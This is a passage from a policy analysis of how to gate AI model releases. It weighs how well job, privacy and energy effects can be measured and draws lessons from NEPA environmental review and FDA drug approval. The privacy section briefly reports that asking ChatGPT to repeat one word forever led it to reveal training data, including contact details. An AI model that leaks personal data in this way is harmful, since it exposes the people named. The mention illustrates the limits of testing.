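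Even if companies have bent the rules in their favor, this is probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the public is better off with the ASL-3 classifiers than without them. That is a reason to keep the frameworks, but not to let companies make the final decision about releases. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but still wants governments to make such decisions, because a competitor with the same test results could have released its own model.

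## Whether effects on jobs, privacy and energy can be known before release

A developer can test a model against a capability threshold before release, though the result is sometimes ambiguous. A gate tied to jobs, privacy or energy requires a different measurement. Its usefulness also depends on how long after release the effect appears and whether anyone can trace it to one model, since blocking the wrong model would not protect anyone.

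### What the 2026 data show about jobs

Economists usually study AI's effect on jobs by comparing unemployment, hiring and pay in occupations that use AI heavily with those in occupations that don't. They can only do this once employers have started using the systems.

In March 2026, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published such a comparison for the United States. They started from a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counted toward an occupation's exposure if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work. They gave automated use full weight and use that only assisted a person half weight. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. They then compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those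 with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The gap grew slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Older workers had no such drop. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

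McCrory's July 2026 analysis used newer government data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, as Lichtenberg reported. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic sells the technology and benefits from a finding of no harm, but outside economists agree. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses a different measure of exposure. It found that since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

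The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research thinks AI may be partly to blame for a poor job market for recent graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026. But hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. When economists controlled for interest rates and other possible causes, the decline in young workers' employment became notable only in 2024. So more than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists still couldn't say how much of the best-documented harm came from AI.

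Call centers have a longer record of decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who leave call centers take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

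That timing fits an AI effect but doesn't prove one. Outsourcing has also kept growing in the Philippines, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry there includes computing and back-office work as well as call centers, so both trends can be real. A minister deciding whether AI destroys clerical jobs could cite either trend.

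None of these studies traces an effect to a particular model. Massenkoff and McCrory use Claude's usage data to estimate exposure, but the workers' employers also buy AI from other companies. The launch of ChatGPT serves only as a starting date for the technology as a whole.

### Why capability doesn't predict the effect

A regulator might hope to predict a model's effect on jobs from tests of what it can do, instead of waiting to see the effect. Software is a good field for checking whether this works, because AI is very good at writing code and developers leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less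 likely to be using AI already.

Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four app marketplaces had grown moderately, but total use of new apps had not increased.

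Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. A simplified version with a single stage shows how much this matters. If *A* is the code that AI helps produce and *H* is the human effort spent on it, both starting at 1 and given equal weight, then:

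output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *A* to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, raises output by 24% if human effort stays the same. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Scores on a coding test could therefore improve a lot with almost no effect on what reaches customers. A model that could also do the reviewing might suddenly have a much larger effect, and a coding test alone wouldn't be enough to predict that either.

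The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, and software may not be typical of other work. Even a perfect forecast of output wouldn't be enough to predict the number of jobs, because a firm whose developers release 30% more software could ship as much as before with 23% fewer developers, or keep them all and ship more. SIEPR cites a study in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over two years, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI.

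Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar gap between ability and use. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people's use of Claude covered 33%. The government's ten-year employment projections are slightly weaker for occupations where people use Claude more, but they don't correlate with theoretical ability alone. Massenkoff and McCrory also recall a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

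### A jobs trigger, worked through

Suppose a law forbids the sale of new office AI systems once unemployment in the most exposed occupations has risen by one percentage point since 2022. By SIEPR's figures, it has already risen by 0.77 points, so the ban would be close to taking effect. But unemployment rose slightly more among the workers least exposed to AI, so the ban would be a response mostly to a weaker economy. A recession would easily trigger it. Unemployment doubled in the 2007–2009 recession. If it doubled among the most exposed workers today, it would rise from about 3% to 6%, an increase of three points when the law allows one.

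A better trigger would subtract the rise among unexposed workers from the rise among exposed workers. On SIEPR's figures the result is −0.08 points, so the gate stays open. This works when a downturn hits both groups equally, but downturns often hit one group harder, as these invented cases illustrate.

| What happens | Rise among exposed workers | Rise among unexposed workers | Difference | Result |
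|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recession hits everyone equally | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | The gate correctly stays open |
| High interest rates hurt office hiring, with no AI effect | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | False alarm |
| AI adds 1.5 points for exposed workers while a slump mostly hits manual jobs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The gate misses a real effect |

Other events can be mistaken for AI's effects on jobs, or can hide them. Interest rates may explain part of the recent fall in office hiring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers with little exposure to AI, who more often had to work in person.

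Survey error is another source of mistakes. US unemployment figures come from a survey that contacts about 60,000 households a month, as described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. Even the national rate must move by about 0.21 percentage points in a month for the change to be statistically significant, according to the bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were that large. The error is generally larger for smaller groups, such as workers in exposed occupations, under the formula in the bureau's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018).

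Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a difference of roughly one point, so the trigger is close to the smallest difference the survey can detect. A one-point difference would be just significant at the usual 95% level if each quarterly reading had a standard error of 0.51 points. With that error, each reading would have a 2.5% chance of reaching one point even if AI had no effect. Over five years of quarterly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the true difference were exactly one point, each reading would have a 50% chance of falling below the trigger.

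Legislators could require two high readings in a row, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm over five years to about 1%. But a true one-point difference would then have only a 25% chance of closing the gate in its first two quarters. The rule would probably perform worse in practice, because a single quarter's estimate would be noisier than Massenkoff and McCrory's, which pools several years of data, and because the Bureau interviews the same households several times, so errors can persist from one reading to the next.

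The trigger would also come late, because employers need time to adopt a system and may stop hiring long before they lay anyone off. Many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation in the survey, so they wouldn't count as unemployed in an exposed one, and the trigger would mostly miss the fall in hiring of young workers. At call centers, where the decline is clearer, Revelio Labs' count implies that the first annual fall came in about the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch. A gate that closed this late would hold back models that had nothing to do with the layoffs, while the systems that replaced the workers stayed in use.

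A trigger based on national unemployment would be less noisy but would come even later. Anthropic would support slowing displacement if the rate reached 10%, up from 4.2% in June 2026. If all the new unemployment fell on the most exposed quarter of workers, their own rate would have to rise by about 23 points, from 3% to 26%, before the national rate reached 10%. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labor force participation, and it wants AI companies to report how customers deploy their systems. Those data might give earlier warning, but each added indicator would also increase the chance of a false alarm.

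### What an auditor can check about privacy

Effects on privacy are easier to assess before release, because they depend partly on what the developer has already done. An auditor can check the training data records to see whether the developer used medical forums or its own customers' chats, and lawyers can examine whether it had the right to use them. European Union law requires one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, such as consent, and privacy regulators have ordered some AI services to stop over such questions. A court may later disagree with the lawyers, but it can rule before the model is widely used.

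Testers can also measure whether a model leaks its training data. For example, they can add 1,000 records to the data, each with a made-up name and phone number. After training, they give the model each name and count how often it produces the right phone number. They compare that count with the model's success on 1,000 similar records that they left out of the data. If the model gets 30 of the planted phone numbers right and none of the others, it has memorized about 3% of the planted records. The developer can then remove duplicates from the data, train again and repeat the test. Like a capability test, this test gives a numerical result for a specific model before release.

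A privacy test has the same weakness as a capability test, since testers find only the leaks they try to cause. In 2023, about a year after its launch, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal passages of its training data, including people's contact details.

The other effects on privacy depend on how people use a model. The same model can summarize a company's sales figures or search its employees' private messages for signs that they want to join a union. A developer can test before release whether the model can infer where someone lives from a photograph, but cannot know how many stalkers or police forces will use it for that. People may never find out that someone used a system on them, so the harm can stay hidden for years, and no survey measures it as surveys measure unemployment. An investigator could use an operator's logs to connect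 a case to a particular model, if the operator kept them and the investigator could see them.

A gate on these uses would work better if it applied to the organization buying the AI system. Before an immigration agency starts using one, for example, an auditor can ask what data the agency will feed in, how long it will keep the results and who can see them. Nobody can answer those questions about a general chatbot when it is released.

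### Energy has a meter, but the meter belongs to a building

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that this will rise to 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The increase of 515 terawatt-hours is about what 2,900 data centers of 20 megawatts, the size at which S. 4214's power test starts, would use in a year at full load.

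Officials can measure this load well for a single site. The owner has to state how much power the site will need when applying for a grid connection, so the utility has a figure before construction starts. Once the site opens, a meter records its actual use. The figure in the application is a maximum, and some planned sites never open, but a regulator can write the maximum into the permit and enforce it. The site's effect on electricity bills is much harder to predict.

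The electricity that a model release will add can't be measured beforehand. Developers have already used the electricity for training by the time they ask to release a model, so a gate on release can't save it. The electricity for answering users depends on how many there are. Suppose a new model uses 0.3 watt-hours per answer, which the developer can measure before release. It would use about 55 gigawatt-hours a year at 500 million answers a day, and about 550 at 5 billion. Nobody knows before release which is closer. If four fifths of those answers would otherwise have come from an older model that used just as much electricity per answer, the release would add only a fifth of the total.

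Outsiders can't separate one model's energy use from another's after release either, because a data center may run dozens of models and the same model may run in data centers on several continents. The developer could log and publish computing time by model, and a law could require that. But even an accurate log would mainly measure the model's popularity.

### Measuring the society instead of the model

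If nobody can predict a model's effects, a regulator could check whether the country is ready for them. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to do this. They argue that tests of a model's abilities predict risk poorly without information about the place where people will use it. Their indicators fall into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as few hospital beds per person or heavy reliance on online banking.
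- **Coping capacity** covers what helps right after an attack, such as stockpiles of medicine or a large number of cybersecurity professionals.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term protection, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or training people in computer security.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data, but the results were hard to interpret. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, yet it ranked fifth in the world for the capacity of its health system. Gandhi and colleagues had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they couldn't judge whether Australia was prepared, and they didn't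 attempt an overall score.

So the framework can't yet serve as a trigger. A rule that kept a model out of a country until its score reached 70 would need a score, a reason for choosing 70, and a way to decide which of two conflicting indicators was right. Gandhi and colleagues recommend using the results only as a preliminary input to decisions. The prototype also covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, not jobs, privacy or energy.

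Single indicators are more promising as release conditions. According to the index Gandhi and colleagues used, Australia didn't require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A legislature could hold back models with dangerous biological skills until such a requirement was in force, and anyone could check whether it was. But the developer couldn't meet that condition by itself, and a government that disliked the model could keep it out by not introducing the requirement.

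A similar list for jobs might include how quickly each state pays unemployment claims, how many workers qualify, and whether wage insurance exists. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic many states took months to put emergency extensions of unemployment benefits in place. A regulator can measure all this before a release, which would help estimate *r*, the share of the harm that people can undo, though it wouldn't show whether layoffs were coming. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a related stress test for Europe, which would examine what would happen to benefits, education and tax revenue if half of knowledge work became automatable within three to five years.

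This kind of preparation is gaining support among AI safety researchers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience a separate area of research because preventing harm had proved insufficient. It recommends that societies prepare for failures and misuse, which a country can do whether or not it also delays releases.

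### How well each question could drive a gate

The ranking below puts energy first because officials can assess and limit a site's load before construction, but this applies only to a gate on data centers. For a gate on model releases, privacy would come first because leakage tests and training data checks apply to the model itself. Jobs come last for either gate.

| Rank | Question | What officials could measure | When the answer appears | Can they trace it to one model? | Gate it could support |
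|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy | Planned and actual load at each site | Before construction, then continuously | No, only to a site, unless developers report use by model | A limit on a new data center's load |
| 2 | Privacy | Data sources, legal grounds and leakage; later, how buyers use the system | Before release for the model; months, years or never for its uses | Yes for leakage; for uses, only with good logs | A check before release, plus a separate check on sensitive buyers |
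| 3 | Jobs | Unemployment, hiring and pay in exposed occupations | Often years after release, and mixed with the business cycle | No | At most a brake on later systems, with frequent false and late alarms |

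## What environmental impact review shows about required studies

A legislature can require officials to study an effect even when nobody can predict it well. The United States has done this since January 1, 1970, when President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study how a project would affect the environment before they build, fund or approve it. The law's record gives some idea of how an AI gate would work if its release condition were a finished study.

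### From exclusion to lawsuit

NEPA covers only federal actions, so it does not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit. For covered projects, the agency first decides how much study is necessary. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, defines three forms of review in its *Terminology and Index* (2010). Congress added deadlines and page limits in 2023.

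| Form of review | When an agency uses it | Deadline | Page limit, without appendices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The project belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | The agency doesn't yet know whether the effect will be significant | 1 year | 75 |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency expects a significant effect | 2 years | 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects |

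Agencies complete about 99% of reviews with one of the two shorter forms, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). An assessment ends either in a finding that the project will have no significant impact or in a decision to write a full statement.

To prepare a full statement, the agency announces its plans and writes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. Until 2025, the council's rules required every agency to publish the draft, invite comments from the public and other agencies, and respond to them in the final version. The agency then had to wait at least 30 days before announcing its decision.

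Opponents who think the study is inadequate can sue. A court can cancel the agency's decision but can't order the agency to reduce the harm, as *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) explains.

### A required study without a required result

The leading case on this point concerns a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service studied five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It looked at air quality, traffic and 75 species of wildlife, among other things, and decided to issue a permit. Opponents argued that it first needed a complete plan for protecting the valley's air and mule deer.

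In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) prohibits "uninformed" agency decisions but not unwise ones. The Forest Service could have approved a ski resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the local herd, provided it had studied the effects first. Under a similar law for AI, an agency could publish an estimate that a new system would eliminate 40,000 clerks' jobs and approve the system a month later.

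The same case dealt with what an agency must do when it can't get the information it needs. The council's rules had once required a "worst case analysis" in this situation, but the council dropped the requirement in 1986, after critics pointed out that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Since then, agencies have only had to summarize the credible evidence and evaluate it by accepted scientific methods. An agency can therefore satisfy NEPA without knowing the effects, if it documents well what is and isn't known. A gate with this rule would avoid the main problem with the clerical-jobs gate, which stays closed until the effects are known, but it could open while the question is still unanswered.

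NEPA's supporters expect the information to influence the decision anyway. The study makes officials think about harm before they commit money, and it informs other governments that may be able to prevent some of it. After the ski resort study, the Forest Service, the federal Environmental Protection Agency, the state and the county signed an agreement to protect the valley. But an appeals court objected that the agreement did not ensure that anyone would design effective measures, let alone carry them out.

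### Why social effects alone don't count

Under the council's former rules, economic or social effects didn't by themselves require an impact statement. An agency that moved 500 jobs to another city wouldn't have needed one. If it also planned to build its new offices on a wetland, it would have had to write a statement that discussed any effects on jobs connected to the physical effects.

The Supreme Court explained the reasons for such a line in a case about Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where one of two reactors had a serious accident in 1979. The other reactor was closed for refueling at the time. When its owner wanted to restart it, a residents' group argued that the government had to study the psychological harm to people nearby and the damage to their communities. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), unanimously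 rejected this, for three main reasons:

- **Causation.** An effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. The restart would release warm water and some radiation, but the residents' distress would come from their perception of a risk.
- **Resources.** Agencies would have to develop psychiatric expertise that they didn't otherwise need, and might have too little time and money left to protect the environment.
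- **Politics.** Officials would find it extremely hard to tell distress caused by a risk from distress at losing a political argument. The Court thought people should take policy disagreements to the political process.

The severity of the harm made no difference. The Court gave the example of strict federal rules that force hospitals to close. Even if many patients died, NEPA wouldn't require an environmental impact statement, because those deaths wouldn't result from a change in the physical environment.

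The causal problem would be worse for AI and jobs. A new data center would affect a clerk's job only through the developers who use the building, the models they run there and the employers who buy access. The problem of expertise would be smaller, because a labor department already employs economists. The political problem would be at least as large, since people who oppose office automation on principle would also have good reason to ask for another study. The Court was interpreting an environmental law, and it left Congress free to require more. Its decision therefore does not legally prevent a jobs study, but it does suggest that the scope of one would be hard to limit.

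### How long the studies take

The council's 2025 report covers 1,903 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The median time from the first public notice to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Of the 2024 statements, 41% took two years or less. Some statements take far longer, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

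These figures leave out any work before the notice, so an agency could appear faster by issuing the notice later. They also leave out the time between the final statement and the decision, a median of 2.8 months. But they include periods when work stopped for reasons unrelated to the review, such as a developer changing its plans. The council says it is too early to tell how much the 2023 deadlines have helped, because agencies had started many of the recent statements before Congress set those deadlines.

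In the earlier illustration of the value of waiting, the longest worthwhile wait was 2.2 years, and only if the study was certain to settle the question and the harm was entirely irreversible. On those assumptions, about half of the environmental impact statements finished in 2024 would have taken too long. A study of one AI model would also be out of date by the time it appeared.

Environmental impact statements have become much longer. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that state highway departments drafted 423 statements in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages. Fifty years later, a federal board wrote more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railroad in Utah. The Department of Energy's statements cost an average of $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012, compared with $110,000 for its shorter assessments. A large AI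 developer could easily afford either, but a small one might not be able to.

### How often opponents sue

Estimates of how often NEPA leads to lawsuits range from 0.22% to 28%, mainly because researchers count different things. The lower figure, from a 2020 study by John Ruple and Kayla Race, is a share of all NEPA decisions, most of which are exclusions for minor actions. Bennon and Wilson looked only at major projects, searching legal databases for lawsuits against 355 energy and transportation projects for which agencies had finished an impact statement between 2010 and 2018. They found suits against 28% of the projects, and 89% of those projects faced at least one NEPA claim.

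The rate was highest for solar energy, at nearly two-thirds. It was 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind energy and 31% for transmission lines. So a law meant to protect the environment has often given opponents a way to challenge clean energy. Similarly, an AI gate meant to protect workers could delay a system that helps them find jobs, because opponents can sue over any product the gate covers.

By the fall of 2022, 47% of the projects were operating, 24% were under construction, and 16% were in planning. Developers had canceled the other 14%. Controversial or badly planned projects may be more likely both to attract lawsuits and to fail, so Bennon and Wilson don't claim that lawsuits caused the cancellations. Their sample leaves out projects that developers gave up before the agency finished its statement, so it can't show how many projects the study itself discouraged.

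Agencies won about 80% of the court challenges examined in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to loosen the law. Lawsuits can still affect how agencies prepare their reviews, because an agency that expects to be sued has a reason to study everything an opponent might raise. A 2022 study that Bennon and Wilson cite identified a culture of "litigation aversion" at the Forest Service as a possible source of delay and unwieldy documents.

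### Whether review changed the projects

Researchers know much more about the cost of NEPA reviews than about their benefits. Bennon and Wilson think it reasonable to conclude that NEPA has led agencies to make somewhat less harmful choices, because it makes them consider the harm and compare alternatives. But they say nobody can prove this, since there is no otherwise identical United States without the law to compare with. They apply the same caution to claims that NEPA is to blame for the high cost of American infrastructure.

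The best evidence cited that projects changed comes from freeways. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that real spending per mile more than tripled between 1956 and 1993, while the prices of materials and labor barely changed. After 1970, freeways had more bends and more structures, such as bridges, which suggests that residents could now make builders go around or over things. NEPA may have contributed to this, but so may rising incomes and other new laws. The finding also doesn't show whether the changes were worth the money.

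Other evidence suggests that agencies don't always treat the study mainly as a way to learn about harm. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked likely environmental impacts below the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention when deciding whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement. NEPA also doesn't generally require agencies to check whether their predictions were right. An AI law could require a follow-up study, which would help later regulators judge how far to trust a forecast of job losses.

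### How Washington has narrowed the law

The 2023 deadlines were the first in the statute itself, but an agency can extend them, and appendices don't count toward the page limits. A larger change came in February 2025, when the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* withdrew the common rules that had governed reviews since 1978. The council was acting on President Trump's executive order to speed up energy production. It made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026, and each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

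In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed Utah railroad that would carry crude oil from a remote basin to the national rail network. An appeals court had canceled the Surface Transportation Board's approval because the 3,600-page environmental impact statement didn't adequately cover the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh called the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025). He told courts to defer substantially to agencies and allowed agencies to ignore the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

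Three justices agreed with the result but would have decided the case on narrower grounds. Justice Sotomayor reasoned that the board didn't have to study harm from drilling and refining because it had no legal authority to reject a railroad over what other companies did with the oil.

Either approach would exclude most of AI's social effects from a review of a data center. An official who approves a power line to the site has no authority over the employers who will use the models, and clerks would lose their jobs later and elsewhere. A law that tied data center approvals to effects on jobs would have to explicitly include such distant effects.

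Lower courts have followed *Seven County* closely. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, report that courts have extended the decision from full environmental impact statements to shorter environmental assessments. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court left some close questions open, including when two projects count as separate. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over," according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers.

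Agencies won 72% of all the NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided in 2025, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP). NAEP reports that they won 92% of the 13 cases that came after the *Seven County* decision. The sample is small, and a different mix of cases could account for some of the difference.

Agencies have also begun to do less. In June 2025 the Interior Department finished an impact statement for a coal mine without publishing a draft, under special procedures for the energy emergency President Trump had declared. The National Law Review reports that the department considers the statement sufficient under *Seven County*, and that opponents have challenged it. Lazarus (2025) fears, in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, that the Court's reasoning could contribute to a broader unraveling of environmental law.

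These changes make NEPA faster and more predictable, and so more workable in one sense. But a gate must also affect decisions, and the study may have little effect if an agency can skip the draft, leave out distant effects and expect courts to defer to it. The changes also show how much a gate can weaken without a vote to repeal it.

### Capture by applicants and by opponents

A company that wants a permit would like the study to predict little harm. The Council on Environmental Quality's former rules, reprinted in its *Regulations for Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2005), were meant to limit the company's influence. The permitting agency had to write the full environmental impact statement itself or choose the contractor who wrote it, and the contractor had to declare that it had no stake in the outcome. Applicants could write the shorter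 environmental assessments, which the agency then had to evaluate. Since 2023, Congress has let applicants prepare full statements too, under the agency's supervision.

Consultants have a conflict of interest, since one who predicts serious harm may not get hired again. But a motive isn't enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Comparing the forecasts in applicants' and agencies' studies with what later happened at similar projects would provide better evidence, but few agencies have the data because follow-up isn't routine. AI regulators would face the same conflict if they relied on developers to assess their own products, and they would have even fewer independent experts to hire.

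Opponents can delay a project by suing, even if the lawsuit fails. The Breakthrough Institute found that advocacy groups and other nonprofits brought 72% of the challenges. Ten groups brought 67% of the challenges to forest management projects. They lost 77% of those cases, but those losing cases still delayed projects by an average of 3.7 years. Bennon and Wilson point out that opponents of a public project may only need to delay it until the next election.

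David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, whose research Bennon and Wilson summarize, found that environmental groups won their lawsuits more often than other plaintiffs did. They argue that groups suing only to cause delay would win less often. This suggests that the lawsuits are not generally in bad faith, though a group that believes in its case can still benefit from the delay.

Defenders of NEPA also dispute how much delay it causes. The Center for Progressive Reform says environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the life of a project. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research organization Resources for the Future, cites evidence that renewable energy projects get through review faster than average and spend much of their development time outside it. Both can be right about the typical project even if a few controversial ones are delayed for years.

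Delay would matter more for AI because a model would be obsolete after 3.7 years, while a forest plan may still be useful. If a lawsuit could keep an AI system off the market until a final ruling, opponents could defeat the system even with a weak case. A law could reduce this risk by allowing sales during the lawsuit unless a judge found that the challengers were likely to win.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

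Canada has required a comparable study of some government AI since 2020. Before a federal department starts using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels.

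The level determines the safeguards. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. That approval is a gate for the highest level, but no score automatically rules out a system. Departments also do their own scoring, and one that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that scored 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

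The requirement remains in force, but there is no well-documented case of a score stopping a system. The published assessments show that departments adopt safeguards, but not whether they would have adopted the same ones anyway. They are also a biased sample, because a department that abandons a system after a bad score has little reason to publish the result. The assessment is much quicker to complete than an impact statement, but it covers only the federal government's own decisions, so an insurer that replaces its clerks with AI doesn't have to complete one.

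Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act extends this idea to some private companies. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organization first uses certain high-risk AI systems. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to a regulator but don't need its approval to start.

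The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Article 27 has therefore applied for at most a few months, too short a time to show whether it will stop or change any systems.

Article 27 applies to the organization using the system, such as a bank, which can answer questions that the developer can't. But the assessment covers the rights of people affected by the system's use, so the bank would have to consider borrowers whom the system might wrongly reject, but probably wouldn't have to count the loan officers it no longer needs.

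## What drug approval shows about gates and capture

The National Environmental Policy Act lets an agency approve a project that it predicts will cause serious harm, but a company usually can't sell a drug if tests predict serious harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept untested drugs off the market since 1938, so researchers have had time to count its mistakes and look for signs that the industry has captured it.

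### Two laws and three phases

Congress created the gate after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but the drug could normally go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that a new drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, and the company must also supply "substantial evidence" that it works.

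The default is different for testing. A company that wants to try a drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Human trials then go through three phases, for which the FDA gives these rough figures:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | What dose is safe? | 70% |
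| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe enough? | 25–30% |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about six get through phase 3. Companies drop most of the others themselves, so the gate affects many decisions that the FDA never makes.

In a phase 3 trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. A large difference between the groups is then probably due to the drug. The company has to produce this evidence. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* contrasts this requirement with ordinary enforcement, in which agencies short of money and staff investigate after the harm has happened.

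FDA reviewers decide only whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. They don't consider its price, or whether a pill that heals ulcers will put stomach surgeons out of work. In Britain, one agency licenses a drug, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then advises whether the public health service should pay for it. For most of its history, NICE has generally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000–£30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. A drug that fails this test is still legal to sell, but Norway once kept drugs off the market if it saw no medical need for them.

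### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

Thalidomide is the usual example of the gate working. Companies in dozens of countries sold this sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the American application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. But the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the agency hadn't rejected the drug when the harm came to light and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the market, because companies would have tested it on rodents.

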